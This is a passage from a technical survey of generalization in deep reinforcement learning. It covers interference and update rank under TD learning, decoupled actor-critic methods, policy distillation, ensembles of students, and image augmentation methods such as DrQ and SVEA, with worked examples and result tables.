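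Flatness alone does not imply memorization. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a preference for flat regions seems at odds with table-like updates. To explain this, they also appeal to the order of learning. They argue, but do not prove, that a network that must fit jagged targets robustly does best if an update for one state does not change its predictions for neighbouring states. According to the thesis, the penalty's effect on interference is hard to derive because it depends on the network's curvature, so the claim rests largely on experiments.

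### Measuring how updates spread

To measure interference in trained agents, Lyle and colleagues take a sample of transitions and save the network's weights $w$. They make one optimizer step on transition $i$, which gives weights $w_i$, and record how much the prediction changes at every sampled state $x_j$:

$$A_{ij} = V_{w_i}(x_j) - V_w(x_j).$$

They then restore the weights and repeat this for the next transition. The results form the update matrix. For a lookup table, this matrix has non-zero entries only on the diagonal, so it has full rank. A value function with a single weight changes in the same proportions whichever transition it learns from, so its matrix has rank one. The update rank is the number of singular values larger than a tenth of the largest one, so it counts the substantially different ways the sampled updates change the predictions. A high rank suggests memorization,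 while a low rank suggests that what the value function learns from one transition is shared with others.

The count is coarse. For two states with the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

the singular values are $1 + k$ and $1 - k$ when $k$ lies between 0 and 1. The update rank stays at 2 until $k$ exceeds about 0.82, so two states can share 80% of every update and still count as separate. The rank also falls when $k$ approaches −1, where each update pushes the other state the wrong way.

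#### Atari

Lyle and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Atari games and tracked the update rank during training. In games with frequent rewards, the rank started low and had risen substantially after 5 million frames. These networks ended with weaker interference than they had at their random starting weights. Their update matrices came to resemble those of lookup tables, with large entries on the diagonal or in blocks of similar states. C51, which learns a whole distribution of returns, developed similarly. Without rewards, the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts when the targets contain no sharp differences.

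Networks without early rewards are prone to capacity loss, so a low rank is not a sign of health in them. Frequent and rare rewards thus seem to push networks towards opposite problems.

Bootstrapping also can't fully explain the rise. New networks trained by ordinary regression to copy a finished agent's values started with an update rank well below the original agent's, but their rank increased too. Some of the increase may accompany learning to distinguish states.

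#### Procgen

If TD targets cause the weak interference, a network trained only by policy gradients should show stronger interference. Lyle and colleagues tested this on Procgen with ten training levels per game. They compared PPO, whose policy (the actor) and value function (the critic) shared a network, with DAAC, which keeps the two in separate networks. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, DAAC's actor had a much lower rank early on than PPO's shared network. The actor's rank rose later, sometimes above the critic's.

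Comparing DAAC's actor with its critic is less informative than comparing the two actors. For a value function, each matrix entry is a signed change in value, but for a policy it is the size of the change in action probabilities, which can't be negative. A matrix without negative entries tends to have one dominant singular value, and this alone can lower its measured rank. The two actors are measured the same way, so the gap between them is better evidence that value learning changes a shared network. The gap doesn't show that the actor with the lower rank plays better on new levels, because Lyle and colleagues computed the ranks only on training levels.

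### Does supervised learning show the same pattern?

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference and test performance together in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. They defined interference as the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla_w V(x)^\top \nabla_w V(y)$, which is positive when an update that raises the value of $x$ also raises the value of $y$.

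To compare TD with supervised learning, the researchers turned image classification into a game. The agent begins with an 8 by 8 window in the centre of a photograph or a picture of a house number. It can move the window to uncover more of the image or name one of ten categories, and the episode ends when it answers correctly or after 20 steps. They trained agents on this game and ordinary classifiers on the same images, using the same network designs, and tested both on new images.

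Among classifiers, networks with less interference had smaller generalization gaps, with a correlation above 0.9 across all training-set and network sizes. Among TD agents, networks with less interference had larger gaps. That relationship was strong when Bengio and colleagues compared networks trained on the same number of images, provided that number was large enough, but weak when they pooled all sizes. The number of training images explained most of the variation in the gap.

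Networks trained on ordinary regression tasks, such as predicting house prices, also showed a weak negative correlation in the pooled data. The contrast may therefore come partly from the difference between predicting numbers and choosing categories, whatever role bootstrapping plays.

Their Atari experiments separate these explanations better, because every network predicts numbers from the same games. Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one frame and measured how the TD loss changed on frames up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned from fixed targets supplied by an expert agent, the update also reduced the loss on neighbouring frames, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning, the benefit to neighbours was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimizers it was slightly negative. They also varied the amount of bootstrapping directly with TD($\lambda$),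 where $\lambda$ (unrelated to the eigenvalues above) moves the target from one-step bootstrapping at 0 to the full return at 1. The gradients of neighbouring frames became more similar as $\lambda$ approached 1.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the difference to the signs of the TD errors. An update at $x$ reduces the loss at $y$, to first order, in proportion to

$$\delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla_w V(x)^\top \nabla_w V(y).$$

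Neighbouring frames look alike, so their gradients usually point in similar directions. If their TD errors have opposite signs, an update that helps one harms the other. The two alternating states above start this way, with TD errors of 2.08 and −1.9, although both estimates are too low. Fixed targets of 10 and 8 would give both errors the same sign, so the updates would reinforce each other.

In Ms. Pac-Man, networks that combined strong interference with frequent changes of sign between neighbouring frames scored much worse. Very small learning rates weakened the effect but required many more updates. Strong interference therefore hinders learning while the targets are inconsistent, and networks that lose it can learn the training game more easily. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting Q-learning networks as memorizing their data "not unlike table lookup".

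The sign explanation differs from the account by Lyle and colleagues, which depends on when each pattern enters the targets. Both mechanisms lead to weak interference under bootstrapping, and both are compatible with the Atari results. Neither set of experiments shows which mechanism matters more.

### What happens when the assumptions fail?

The exponential formula requires a transition matrix that is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues, so that every error is a sum of patterns, each with its own decay rate. Many simple games do not meet this condition. For example, on a circle of 50 states, most eigenvalues are complex. The formula is easy to fix in this case, because the real part of $\lambda$ sets the decay rate and smooth patterns still decay slowest.

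An episode that passes through a fixed series of states and then ends needs a different calculation. All its eigenvalues are zero, and the eigenvectors are too few to build every pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that only the last state gives a reward and all estimates start at zero. For a state $k$ steps before the last, solving the same TD equation shows that the fraction of the error remaining at time $t$ is

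$$e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{t^j}{j!}.$$

At $t = 10$, TD learning leaves less than 0.01% of the error in the last state, 58% ten steps before it, and 99.8% twenty steps before it. Monte Carlo learning leaves less than 0.01% in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values change by only 1% per step, but the early TD estimates drop steeply from nearly correct to nearly zero. So the eigenvalue formula fails here, but its main prediction still holds, that early estimates change much more abruptly between states than the values they eventually approach.

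As the agent improves, its policy changes, and so do the transition matrix, its eigenvectors and the true values. The formula therefore applies at most to periods of training when the policy hardly changes.

The theory also follows average updates and ignores the noise of learning from a limited sample of episodes. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues included this noise in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for value functions that are linear in fixed features. They found that the error can plateau for long periods at a level that depends on the learning rate, the discount factor and the features. A smooth error that persists in a real agent might therefore reflect noise as well as the slow decay in the formula.

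Learning differences early also has a benefit. An agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, so an error shared by all of them doesn't change its choice. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) compares TD learning with direct estimation from observed returns and finds TD especially good at estimating the difference in value between two states or actions. In the two-state example, TD had learned 86% of the gap at $t = 1$ and Monte Carlo had learned 63%. The paper studies accuracy with limited data, not generalization to new observations, so it doesn't contradict Lyle and colleagues. But it means the order of learning that may encourage memorization can also help an agent master its training environment.

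### Trainability and generalization

Researchers who study plasticity make a related distinction between trainability, a network's ability to keep reducing its error on the data it currently receives, and generalizability, its ability to apply what it has learned to unseen data. A lookup table is perfectly trainable but can't generalize at all, so a remedy that restores trainability may not restore generalizability.

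*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that for a long time most plasticity research measured only trainability, and it tests generalization as well in supervised networks that learn a long series of tasks. On scrambled images of handwritten characters, an unregularized network lost about 10% in test accuracy over 100 tasks. A small language model learning a series of ciphers lost far more. Shrink and perturb preserved performance on unseen ciphers, while ReDo, which resets inactive units, did not. In these tests, the methods that kept the language model trainable also preserved its ability to generalize.

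Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, made the comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained PPO agents on four simulated walking and running tasks in turn, for three rounds, and varied the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Their plasticity score, from 0 to 1, measures training return at the end of the last round. They also tested each agent with altered friction and recorded how much the generalization gap grew between the first round and the last.

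| Activation function | Plasticity score | Change in generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Smooth-Leaky | 0.39 | −59 |
| Sigmoid | 0.33 | +86 |
| Smooth-Leaky | 0.33 | +36 |
| Swish | 0.31 | +273 |
| PReLU | 0.27 | +36 |

The last column is the average of the middle two of four task results. For Randomized Smooth-Leaky, the paper prints 59 without a minus sign, but the four results it lists give −59, so the gap narrowed.

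The most trainable agents also had shrinking gaps, so this comparison shows no trade-off. PReLU and Smooth-Leaky had almost the same change in gap despite different plasticity scores. The uncertainty is too large to rank the activation functions. On one running task, the gap for Smooth-Leaky grew by 847, with a margin of error of 1,612. Lillo and Cheney also counted the gap as zero when a simulation failed, which made some unsuccessful agents look robust. Altered friction changes the transitions, so even a precise result would not settle how trainability relates to generalization when appearance changes.

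### Interference between looks

Stability and generalization to a new look depend on interference between different pairs of observations. TD learning can become unstable when an update to one state also changes the value of its successor. Robustness to a purple background requires an update made on a black background to carry over to the same situation on purple. Mathematically, these two effects need not be equal. A network that grouped images by latent state could apply each update to the same situation under every look without changing the value of the next situation.

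Image networks start close to the opposite arrangement. They treat consecutive frames as similar because only a few pixels differ, and they treat the same scene with a new background as different because most of the pixels change. The conflict between stability and generalization therefore comes from which observations the network treats as similar.

Lyle and colleagues distinguish two kinds of smoothness. A function can be smooth over time, with similar values in successive states, or smooth over observations, with similar values for similar images. They expect the two to agree in most environments, but not at a door between two levels of a video game, where the frames before and after look quite different but are only one step apart. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for policies. Penalizing abrupt changes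 of action over time does not by itself make a policy act alike in similar states, so the paper also has to assume that nearby states often lead to overlapping sets of next states. If every training episode keeps a black background, no black frame is ever followed by a purple one, so transitions do not link frames that differ only in background color.

A policy can also have weak interference without relying on nuisance features. For example, a lookup table indexed by object positions has no interference, and a new background can't affect it. Conversely, Lyle warns in the thesis that an agent can generalize well among its training observations and still depend on a shortcut.

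The earlier example with a single-number state shows how far apart the two can be. The policy there is $a = k_1 s + k_2 c s$, with $c = 1$ in training and $c = -1$ under the new look. An update at state $s$ under look $c$ moves the action at state $s'$ under look $c'$ in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients:

$$(s,\, cs)\cdot(s',\, c's') = s s'\,(1 + c c').$$

Within training this product is $2ss'$, so every update spreads to every other state, and the update matrix has rank one, the lowest possible. Between the two looks the product is zero, which is why training at $c = 1$ left the actions at $c = -1$ unchanged. If the nuisance input is doubled from $cs$ to $2cs$, the product becomes $5ss'$ within training and $-3ss'$ between looks. The update matrix still has rank one, but each update that improves an action in training now moves the action for the same state under the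 new look in the wrong direction.

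## Can learning the task and generalizing be separated?

An agent needs value estimates while it learns, but a trained policy can act without them. Researchers have therefore tried to keep value learning from shaping the final policy. Some train a separate network to estimate values, while others train a new agent to copy the behaviour of a trained one.

### Same best action, different values

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that predicting values can take more information than acting well. Its example is Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent sees only part of the level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, so moving right is best in both. The first has a black background and takes a trained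 PPO agent 24 steps, while the second has a blue background and takes 50. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values of the two opening screens are about $10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76$ and $10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$.

The levels differ in length, but the end of each level is off the screen, so a network can fit both values only by using details such as the background. If the policy shares that network, it may come to depend on the background too.

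On one Ninja level, the values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly towards the goal, as if the agent had memorized how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. In most Procgen games, agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately and scored higher on new levels. This fits the argument that learning accurate values hurts generalization, but it doesn't show that accurate values caused the low test scores, because the number of training levels affected both.

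### How DAAC and IDAAC work

Giving the policy and the value function separate networks is not enough. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier Procgen experiments in which this made training much worse, with no sign of progress on many games. Policy gradients are noisy, and the value loss gives a shared network a steadier signal for learning useful features. Sharing a network with the value function therefore helps the policy learn the task, even if it hurts generalization.

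DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic) trains the policy network to predict advantages instead. The advantage $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than following the current policy. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the expected return by about 0.0098 on the short level and 0.0095 on the long one. Either drop is about forty times the difference between the two, so a network can predict advantages well without recognizing the level.

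Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and records what happens.
2. The value network's predictions give a TD error $\delta_t$ for each step. The algorithm combines these errors into advantage estimates, $\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$, with $\lambda = 0.95$.
3. The policy network, with weights $\theta$, takes steps to increase
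$$J_\pi(\theta) + \alpha_s S(\theta) - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\,[(A_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \hat A_t)^2],$$
where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S$ rewards randomness in the policy, and the last term penalizes errors in the predicted advantages.
4. The value network learns to predict the discounted rewards that followed each state. It makes nine passes through the data for each pass by the policy network.

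The two networks share no weights, but the value network still influences the policy through $\hat A_t$.

IDAAC (Invariant DAAC) also tries to remove information about the agent's progress through the level. A second network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first came earlier. The discriminator learns to get the order right, while the policy network's image encoder learns to keep it guessing by minimizing

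$$-\tfrac12 \log D - \tfrac12 \log(1 - D),$$

which is lowest at $D = \tfrac12$. This penalizes the use of features such as the timer in *Sonic*. A background that stays the same throughout an episode carries no information about order, so the penalty gives the encoder no direct reason to ignore it. Raileanu and Fergus also acknowledge that ignoring the number of remaining steps will not help in every task.

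### Does DAAC improve generalization or just learning?

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps. With PPO's average scaled to 100, DAAC scored 131 in training and 162 in testing. IDAAC scored 132 and 164, so its extra penalty made little difference overall. Phasic Policy Gradient, an earlier method, separates the two kinds of training but still uses value gradients to update the policy network. It scored higher than DAAC in training, at 145, but lower in testing, at 152.

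The results for individual games are less consistent.

| Game | PPO train / test | PPO gap | IDAAC train / test | IDAAC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 5.5 | 21.8 / 18.5 | 3.3 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 0.9 | 24.6 / 23.3 | 1.3 |
| Ninja | 7.3 / 5.9 | 1.4 | 8.9 / 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 0.8 |

In Plunder, PPO had almost no generalization gap, and IDAAC's much higher test score came from learning the game better. In Maze, the gap shrank because IDAAC scored lower than PPO in training, while its test score was about the same. The gap even grew in Ninja, the game Raileanu and Fergus use to explain the problem. BigFish is the best result in the table, since the training and test scores both rose and the gap narrowed.

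Two further versions show that DAAC needs both of its changes. One kept the separate value network but trained the policy network to predict values instead of advantages. The other added advantage prediction to PPO's shared network. Both did worse than DAAC in training and testing on most games.

Raileanu and Fergus also changed only the backgrounds of 1,000 observations from each of three games. The internal features and predictions of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than PPO's, but there was no significant difference in how much the action probabilities changed. The researchers consider the comparison of action probabilities inconclusive, because several Procgen actions have the same effect. The smaller change in predictions is also weak evidence, because DAAC predicts advantages, which are usually much smaller than the values PPO predicts.

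Control tasks with videos in the background gave a clearer result. The researchers trained agents on 80% of the videos and tested them on the rest. DAAC and IDAAC earned more reward than PPO on the unfamiliar videos, although some of that advantage may come from learning the tasks better.

### Copying a trained agent into a new network

Distillation does not change how the original agent is trained. Once trained, that agent (the teacher) supplies targets that a new network (the student) learns to match through supervised training. Because the teacher no longer changes, the student's targets are fixed, and it never has to fit the abrupt early targets of TD learning.

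Lyle and colleagues tried three kinds of target. In value distillation, the student copies the teacher's value for every action by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \big(Q_S(s, a) - Q_T(s, a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $S$ stands for student and $T$ for teacher. In behaviour cloning, the student maximizes $\log \pi_S(a \mid s)$ for the actions $a$ that the teacher took. In policy distillation, it copies the teacher's full set of action probabilities by minimizing

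$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S(s)\,\|\,\pi_T(s))\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The two policy-based methods also include a small bonus for randomness.

#### Atari

The Atari teachers were deep Q-networks trained for 50 million frames. Each student received as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million frames of play. Lyle and colleagues added random noise to the images and checked whether each network still chose the same action. They also blended pairs of images and checked whether the network's action matched its choice for either original.

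Students trained by either value distillation or behaviour cloning were more consistent than their teachers on both tests. Behaviour cloning was the most robust and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of four games. The scores matter because a policy that always pressed the same button would pass both tests perfectly. The students may also have benefited from extra data, which the teachers could collect during distillation.

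The appendix compares several ways of copying values. Students that copied the values of all actions played much better than those that copied only the value of the action taken. Students that copied advantages played well and had the lowest update rank of any method. This suggests that advantages are smoother than values and supports their use in DAAC.

#### Procgen

On Procgen, Lyle and colleagues distilled the PPO agents from their interference tests, using only data from the training levels. The paper reports significantly better test performance in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight, but it shows the results only as learning curves. Neither the paper's appendix nor the thesis's has a table of the scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

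In the thesis, Lyle describes these results more cautiously. Distillation usually narrowed the generalization gap slightly, but not in Maze. Where the gap was moderate, most students scored about the same as the teacher on test levels, with slight improvements in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Jumper and StarPilot. In the two games where the teacher had almost no gap, the student outperformed the teacher on both training and test levels, so distillation can also improve performance on the original task. Lyle expects it to help on new levels only if they are similar enough to the training levels.

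### Replacing the network during training

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blame poor generalization on changes in the training data. They first tested this in image classification, where there is no value function to learn. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through a set of photographs and altered the data during the first 1,000. One version started with a small part of the dataset and two others started with wrong labels, and the researchers gradually restored the full, correct data. After another 1,500 passes, training accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary training, but test accuracy was still considerably lower.

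Their remedy, ITER (Iterated Relearning), replaces the agent's network several times during training. A new student learns to copy the current agent's policy and values, takes over as the agent and continues with reinforcement learning. While it copies, it minimizes

$$\alpha_\pi L_\pi + \alpha_V L_V + L_{\mathrm{PG}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{TD}} L_{\mathrm{TD}}.$$

The first two terms measure how much the student's policy and values differ from the teacher's, and their weights fall to zero by the end of the copying phase. The last two are ordinary reinforcement learning losses, which help prevent a drop in performance when the student takes over.

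In the main version, the student learns from the same batches of data as the teacher while the teacher is still training. The student's targets therefore change slightly during training, but the method needs no extra interaction with the environment. A version that trained the student on a stored dataset performed about as well.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER with PPO. In Multiroom, a grid game with a new layout in every episode, ITER improved returns, especially in layouts with more rooms. It also improved average test performance across six Procgen games. ITER raised both training and test scores in BigFish, but only test scores in Climber.

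Removing value learning can't explain ITER's gains, because its student still learns a value function. DAAC trains the same policy network from start to finish, so its gains can't come from a fresh start. Poor generalization may therefore have at least two causes, value targets and changing targets. Policy distillation removes both, so its results do not show which matters more.

### What can a student learn that its teacher did not?

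A student trained only on its teacher's observations gets no new evidence about which features are nuisances. In the earlier single-number example, where the new look changes $c$ from 1 to $-1$, every optimal teacher chooses $a = -s$ throughout training. The student therefore gets the same targets whichever input its teacher used, and if its weights start at zero, they always end at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.

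| Teacher's weights | Teacher's cost at $c = -1$ | Student's cost at $c = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$, signal only | 0 | $s^2$ |
| $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, both | $s^2$ | $s^2$ |
| $(0, -1)$, nuisance only | $4s^2$ | $s^2$ |

Distillation preserves the teacher's behavior on the training data and discards whatever else its weights encode. This helps if the teacher relied on features irrelevant to the task, but hurts if it relied on the relevant ones.

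In a real network, a student can benefit from starting without the effects of early, inaccurate targets. A student that copies only the policy can also avoid shortcuts that were useful only for predicting values. If the Ninja teacher moves right on both opening screens, its student doesn't need to distinguish the black background from the blue one. But if the teacher's action probabilities differ between the backgrounds, the student learns to copy that difference. The student is also as likely as the teacher to rely on a background that goes with the best action in every training level.

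### Ensembles of students

Student policies that start from different random weights can learn the same behaviour in training and still differ on new observations. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distil the same teacher policy into several students and average their outputs.

In the single-number example, training leaves the difference between the two weights at its starting value. If each starting weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average action of $N$ students has an expected cost at $c = -1$ of

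$$\left(1 + \frac{2}{N}\right)s^2.$$

This is $3s^2$ for one student, $1.2s^2$ for ten and $1.02s^2$ for a hundred. A larger ensemble reduces the effect of random starting weights, but the value never falls below $s^2$ because the data don't show which input is reliable.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts. They consider tasks in which certain transformations, such as rotating the scene, leave the best action unchanged, and the training data include only some of these transformations. With high probability, the student's shortfall from the optimal return is at most

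$$K\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how far a transformation can be from the nearest one in training, and $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the task, the networks and the data. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, smooth dynamics and a teacher that is optimal in training but may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

The researchers tested both parts with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. Training included evenly spaced rotations of the scene, and testing allowed any rotation. For rotations in a plane, $\kappa = 2\sin(\beta/2)$, where $\beta$ is the largest possible angle between a test rotation and the nearest training rotation.

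| Training rotations | $\kappa$ | Students | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

Training returns were 1.16 or 1.17 in every row. A single student with eight rotations did better than a hundred students with four, so more varied data helped more than a much larger ensemble.

### Why the student's data matter

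Training data can be made more varied without adding new environments. In a second version of the arm task, each training environment also had its own starting pose, and a student trained on the teacher's usual episodes had a test return of 0.39. Adding episodes in the same four environments, started from poses the researchers chose to complete the pattern of rotations, raised this to 0.48. Random starting poses worked just as well, with a return of 0.49.

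Weltevrede and colleagues then used Four Rooms, a grid world without an obvious symmetry of this kind. Their teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go, which begins each episode with a period of exploration. The teacher scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in testing. Students generalized significantly better when their data included states reached by exploration, and an ensemble of ten students did better than a single student on every dataset. The best ensemble significantly outperformed the teacher on new layouts. Collecting its data took roughly one million steps, about 12% as many as training the teacher.

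The student also needs good targets in the extra states. One dataset mixed the teacher's episodes with episodes from an agent that only explored. It worked well for distillation, because the teacher supplied its own action probabilities for every state, but badly for behaviour cloning, which also copied the exploring agent's actions.

Extra states can expose a shortcut only if the feature it relies on varies in them. In *Sonic*, if the character wandered for a while before normal play, it would reach the same place at different timer readings. As long as the teacher still acted well, the data would then show that the timer does not determine the best action. But a teacher that chose its moves by the timer would supply wrong targets in those states.

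An agent never sees a purple frame in the platform game with black backgrounds, however widely it explores. Adding purple frames to the student's data would not help if the teacher supplied their targets, because the student would copy the teacher's mistakes on those frames.

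## Does varying the observations during training help?

Designers vary the observations during training because an agent can use what it has learned from one version of a scene to learn from another. If the same scene appears on a black background and a purple one, both images show the same latent state, so the best action and its value are the same. What the agent has learned from the black version can therefore provide the training target for the purple one.

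With domain randomization, researchers alter the simulator so that each episode gets new colours, textures or lighting, which amounts to drawing a new $\theta$ in $o = \phi_\theta(s)$. With data augmentation, they instead alter images the simulator has already produced. A transformation $f(o, \nu)$ might shift an image or blend it with a photograph, and the random parameter $\nu$ sets the details.

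*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) cites an early success of domain randomization. Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in simulated scenes, and randomizing the visuals of those scenes made the network work better on real ones.

A simulator can recolour one object and render everything else correctly around it. But domain randomization requires control over the process that generates the data, as Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) point out in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. Augmentation needs only stored images, and it can change the appearance of one stored transition in many ways without the agent having to play more. In their method, the agent still plays on unaltered images, so unlike an agent trained with domain randomization, it never has to recover from the mistakes it would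 make when the appearance changes.

### How variation removes a shortcut

In the earlier single-number example, the agent observes $(s, cs)$ and the best action is $-s$. With $c$ fixed at 1, gradient descent from zero gives both inputs the same weight, and the policy fails when $c$ becomes $-1$. Suppose training instead draws a new $c$ for every observation, with a mean of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The expected cost is then

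$$s^2\left[(1 + k_1 + k_2)^2 + \sigma^2 k_2^2\right].$$

The second term penalizes any weight on the nuisance input. However small $\sigma^2$ is, only $(k_1, k_2) = (-1, 0)$ has zero cost.

Gradient descent takes longer to remove the shortcut when the variation is smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it needs about 77 times as many steps as with a standard deviation of 1.

Because this policy is linear, removing the shortcut for values of $c$ near 1 also removes it for $c = -1$. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, whose output could stay the same under small changes to a black background but still change when the background is purple. The variation in training therefore usually has to be wide as well as random.

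### Small shifts and strong changes

Weak augmentation preserves most of the visual information in an image. A common example is the random shift. Kostrikov and colleagues extend each side of an 84 by 84 pixel image by 4 pixels, repeating the border pixels, and then cut out a random 84 by 84 window. This moves the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction.

Strong augmentation changes the image substantially. Random overlay blends it with an unrelated photograph. Random convolution passes it through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but not the layout of the scene.

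Random shifts mainly help with the first hurdle. Kostrikov and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on simulated control tasks, using five image encoders with 220,000 to 2.4 million weights. Without augmentation, the larger encoders generally did worse, a sign of overfitting to the agent's limited experience. With random shifts, all five performed about equally well. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, their full method scored 921 after 500,000 steps, close to the 964 of an agent that received the simulator's internal state instead of images. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) describes such augmentation as essential to several later algorithms for learning from images.

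A shifted image still has the same colours and background, so shifts do little to prepare an agent for new ones. Strong augmentation could do more, but earlier studies that Hansen and colleagues review found that most kinds of strong augmentation slowed learning and could even make it diverge.

### How strong augmentation brings back the first hurdle

In TD learning, the target for an image depends on the network's prediction for the next image. If training augments that next image too, the target becomes

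$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(f(s', \nu'), a'),$$

which changes with every random draw of $\nu'$. Suppose the network's value for the next state is 60 under half of the overlaid photographs and 40 under the rest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target moves up or down by 9.9 although nothing in the game has changed. Noisier estimates also worsen the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum.

Hansen and colleagues measured how much altering an image changed the value estimates of agents that had finished training with random shifts. Random convolution and random overlay changed the estimates a lot. Even random shifts, which had been used throughout training, changed them slightly.

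The network may also be unable to fit all the altered images, a problem Hansen and colleagues call over-regularization. Suppose a network estimates value as $w$ times an object's brightness, which is 1 in the clean image and 0.5 after an overlay washes it out. The correct value is 10 for both images. Training only on overlaid images gives $w = 20$, so the network values the clean image at 20. Because no single weight fits both images, training equally on them gives $w = 12$, with estimates of 12 for the clean image and 6 for the overlaid one.

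### Averaging the targets or keeping them clean

DrQ (data-regularized Q), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, reduces the noise by averaging. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, it computes the target from $K$ views of the next image,

$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(f(s', \nu'_k), a'_k),$$

where the policy chooses each action $a'_k$ from the corresponding view. It then trains the network to predict this target from $M$ views of the current image:

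$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Q(f(s, \nu_m), a) - y\right)^2.$$

Kostrikov and colleagues used two views of each state in their main control experiments. If the errors are independent, averaging two views halves the variance of the next-state estimate, so a standard deviation of 10 falls to about 7. Reducing it from 10 to 1 would take 100 views. Averaging does not remove errors that all the views share.

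SVEA (Stabilized Q-Value Estimation under Augmentation), proposed by Hansen and colleagues, removes this source of noise by never applying strong augmentation to the next image:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{\text{tgt}}(s', a')$$

$$L = \alpha\,(Q(s, a) - y)^2 + \beta\,(Q(f(s, \nu), a) - y)^2$$

Here $Q^{\text{tgt}}$ is the target network, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 in most experiments. The first term of the loss keeps the estimates for clean images accurate, and the second trains the network to give the altered image the same value. The policy trains only on clean images, but it becomes robust indirectly because it shares an image encoder with the value function. The "clean" images in the experiments still have random shifts.

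The clean target does not remove over-regularization completely. In the brightness example, a network trained on both images overestimates the clean image's value by 20%, and SVEA computes its targets from that image. If the state leads back to itself and $\gamma = 0.9$, each round of fitting multiplies the old estimate by $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, so the estimate diverges. SVEA therefore relies on a network flexible enough to give both images nearly the same value.

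In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 comparisons across six augmentations and five control tasks. With random convolution, DrQ could match SVEA by averaging over more views, but it needed about six times as much computing time.

A set of robot-arm tasks shows both hurdles. The agents trained in one fixed simulated environment and were then tested in 25 others with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The table gives success rates in training and testing.

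| Method | Reach a target | Follow a moving target | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ with shifts | 100% / 60% | 100% / 69% | 76% / 26% |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59% / 77% | 60% / 89% | 13% / 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% / 89% | 100% / 96% | 72% / 48% |

Adding random convolution to DrQ improved its test results on the first two tasks but made its training results much worse. On the pushing task, the agent hardly learned. Its generalization gap there was only one percentage point, which shows why the gap means little without the test score. SVEA kept most of the training performance and had the best test results on all three tasks, though it still lost a third of its success rate on pushing.

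DrQ with convolution did better in testing than in training on the two easier tasks. Hansen and colleagues suggest this happened because it learned only from altered images, so the ordinary training scene was unfamiliar to it.

### Consistency terms for policy-gradient agents

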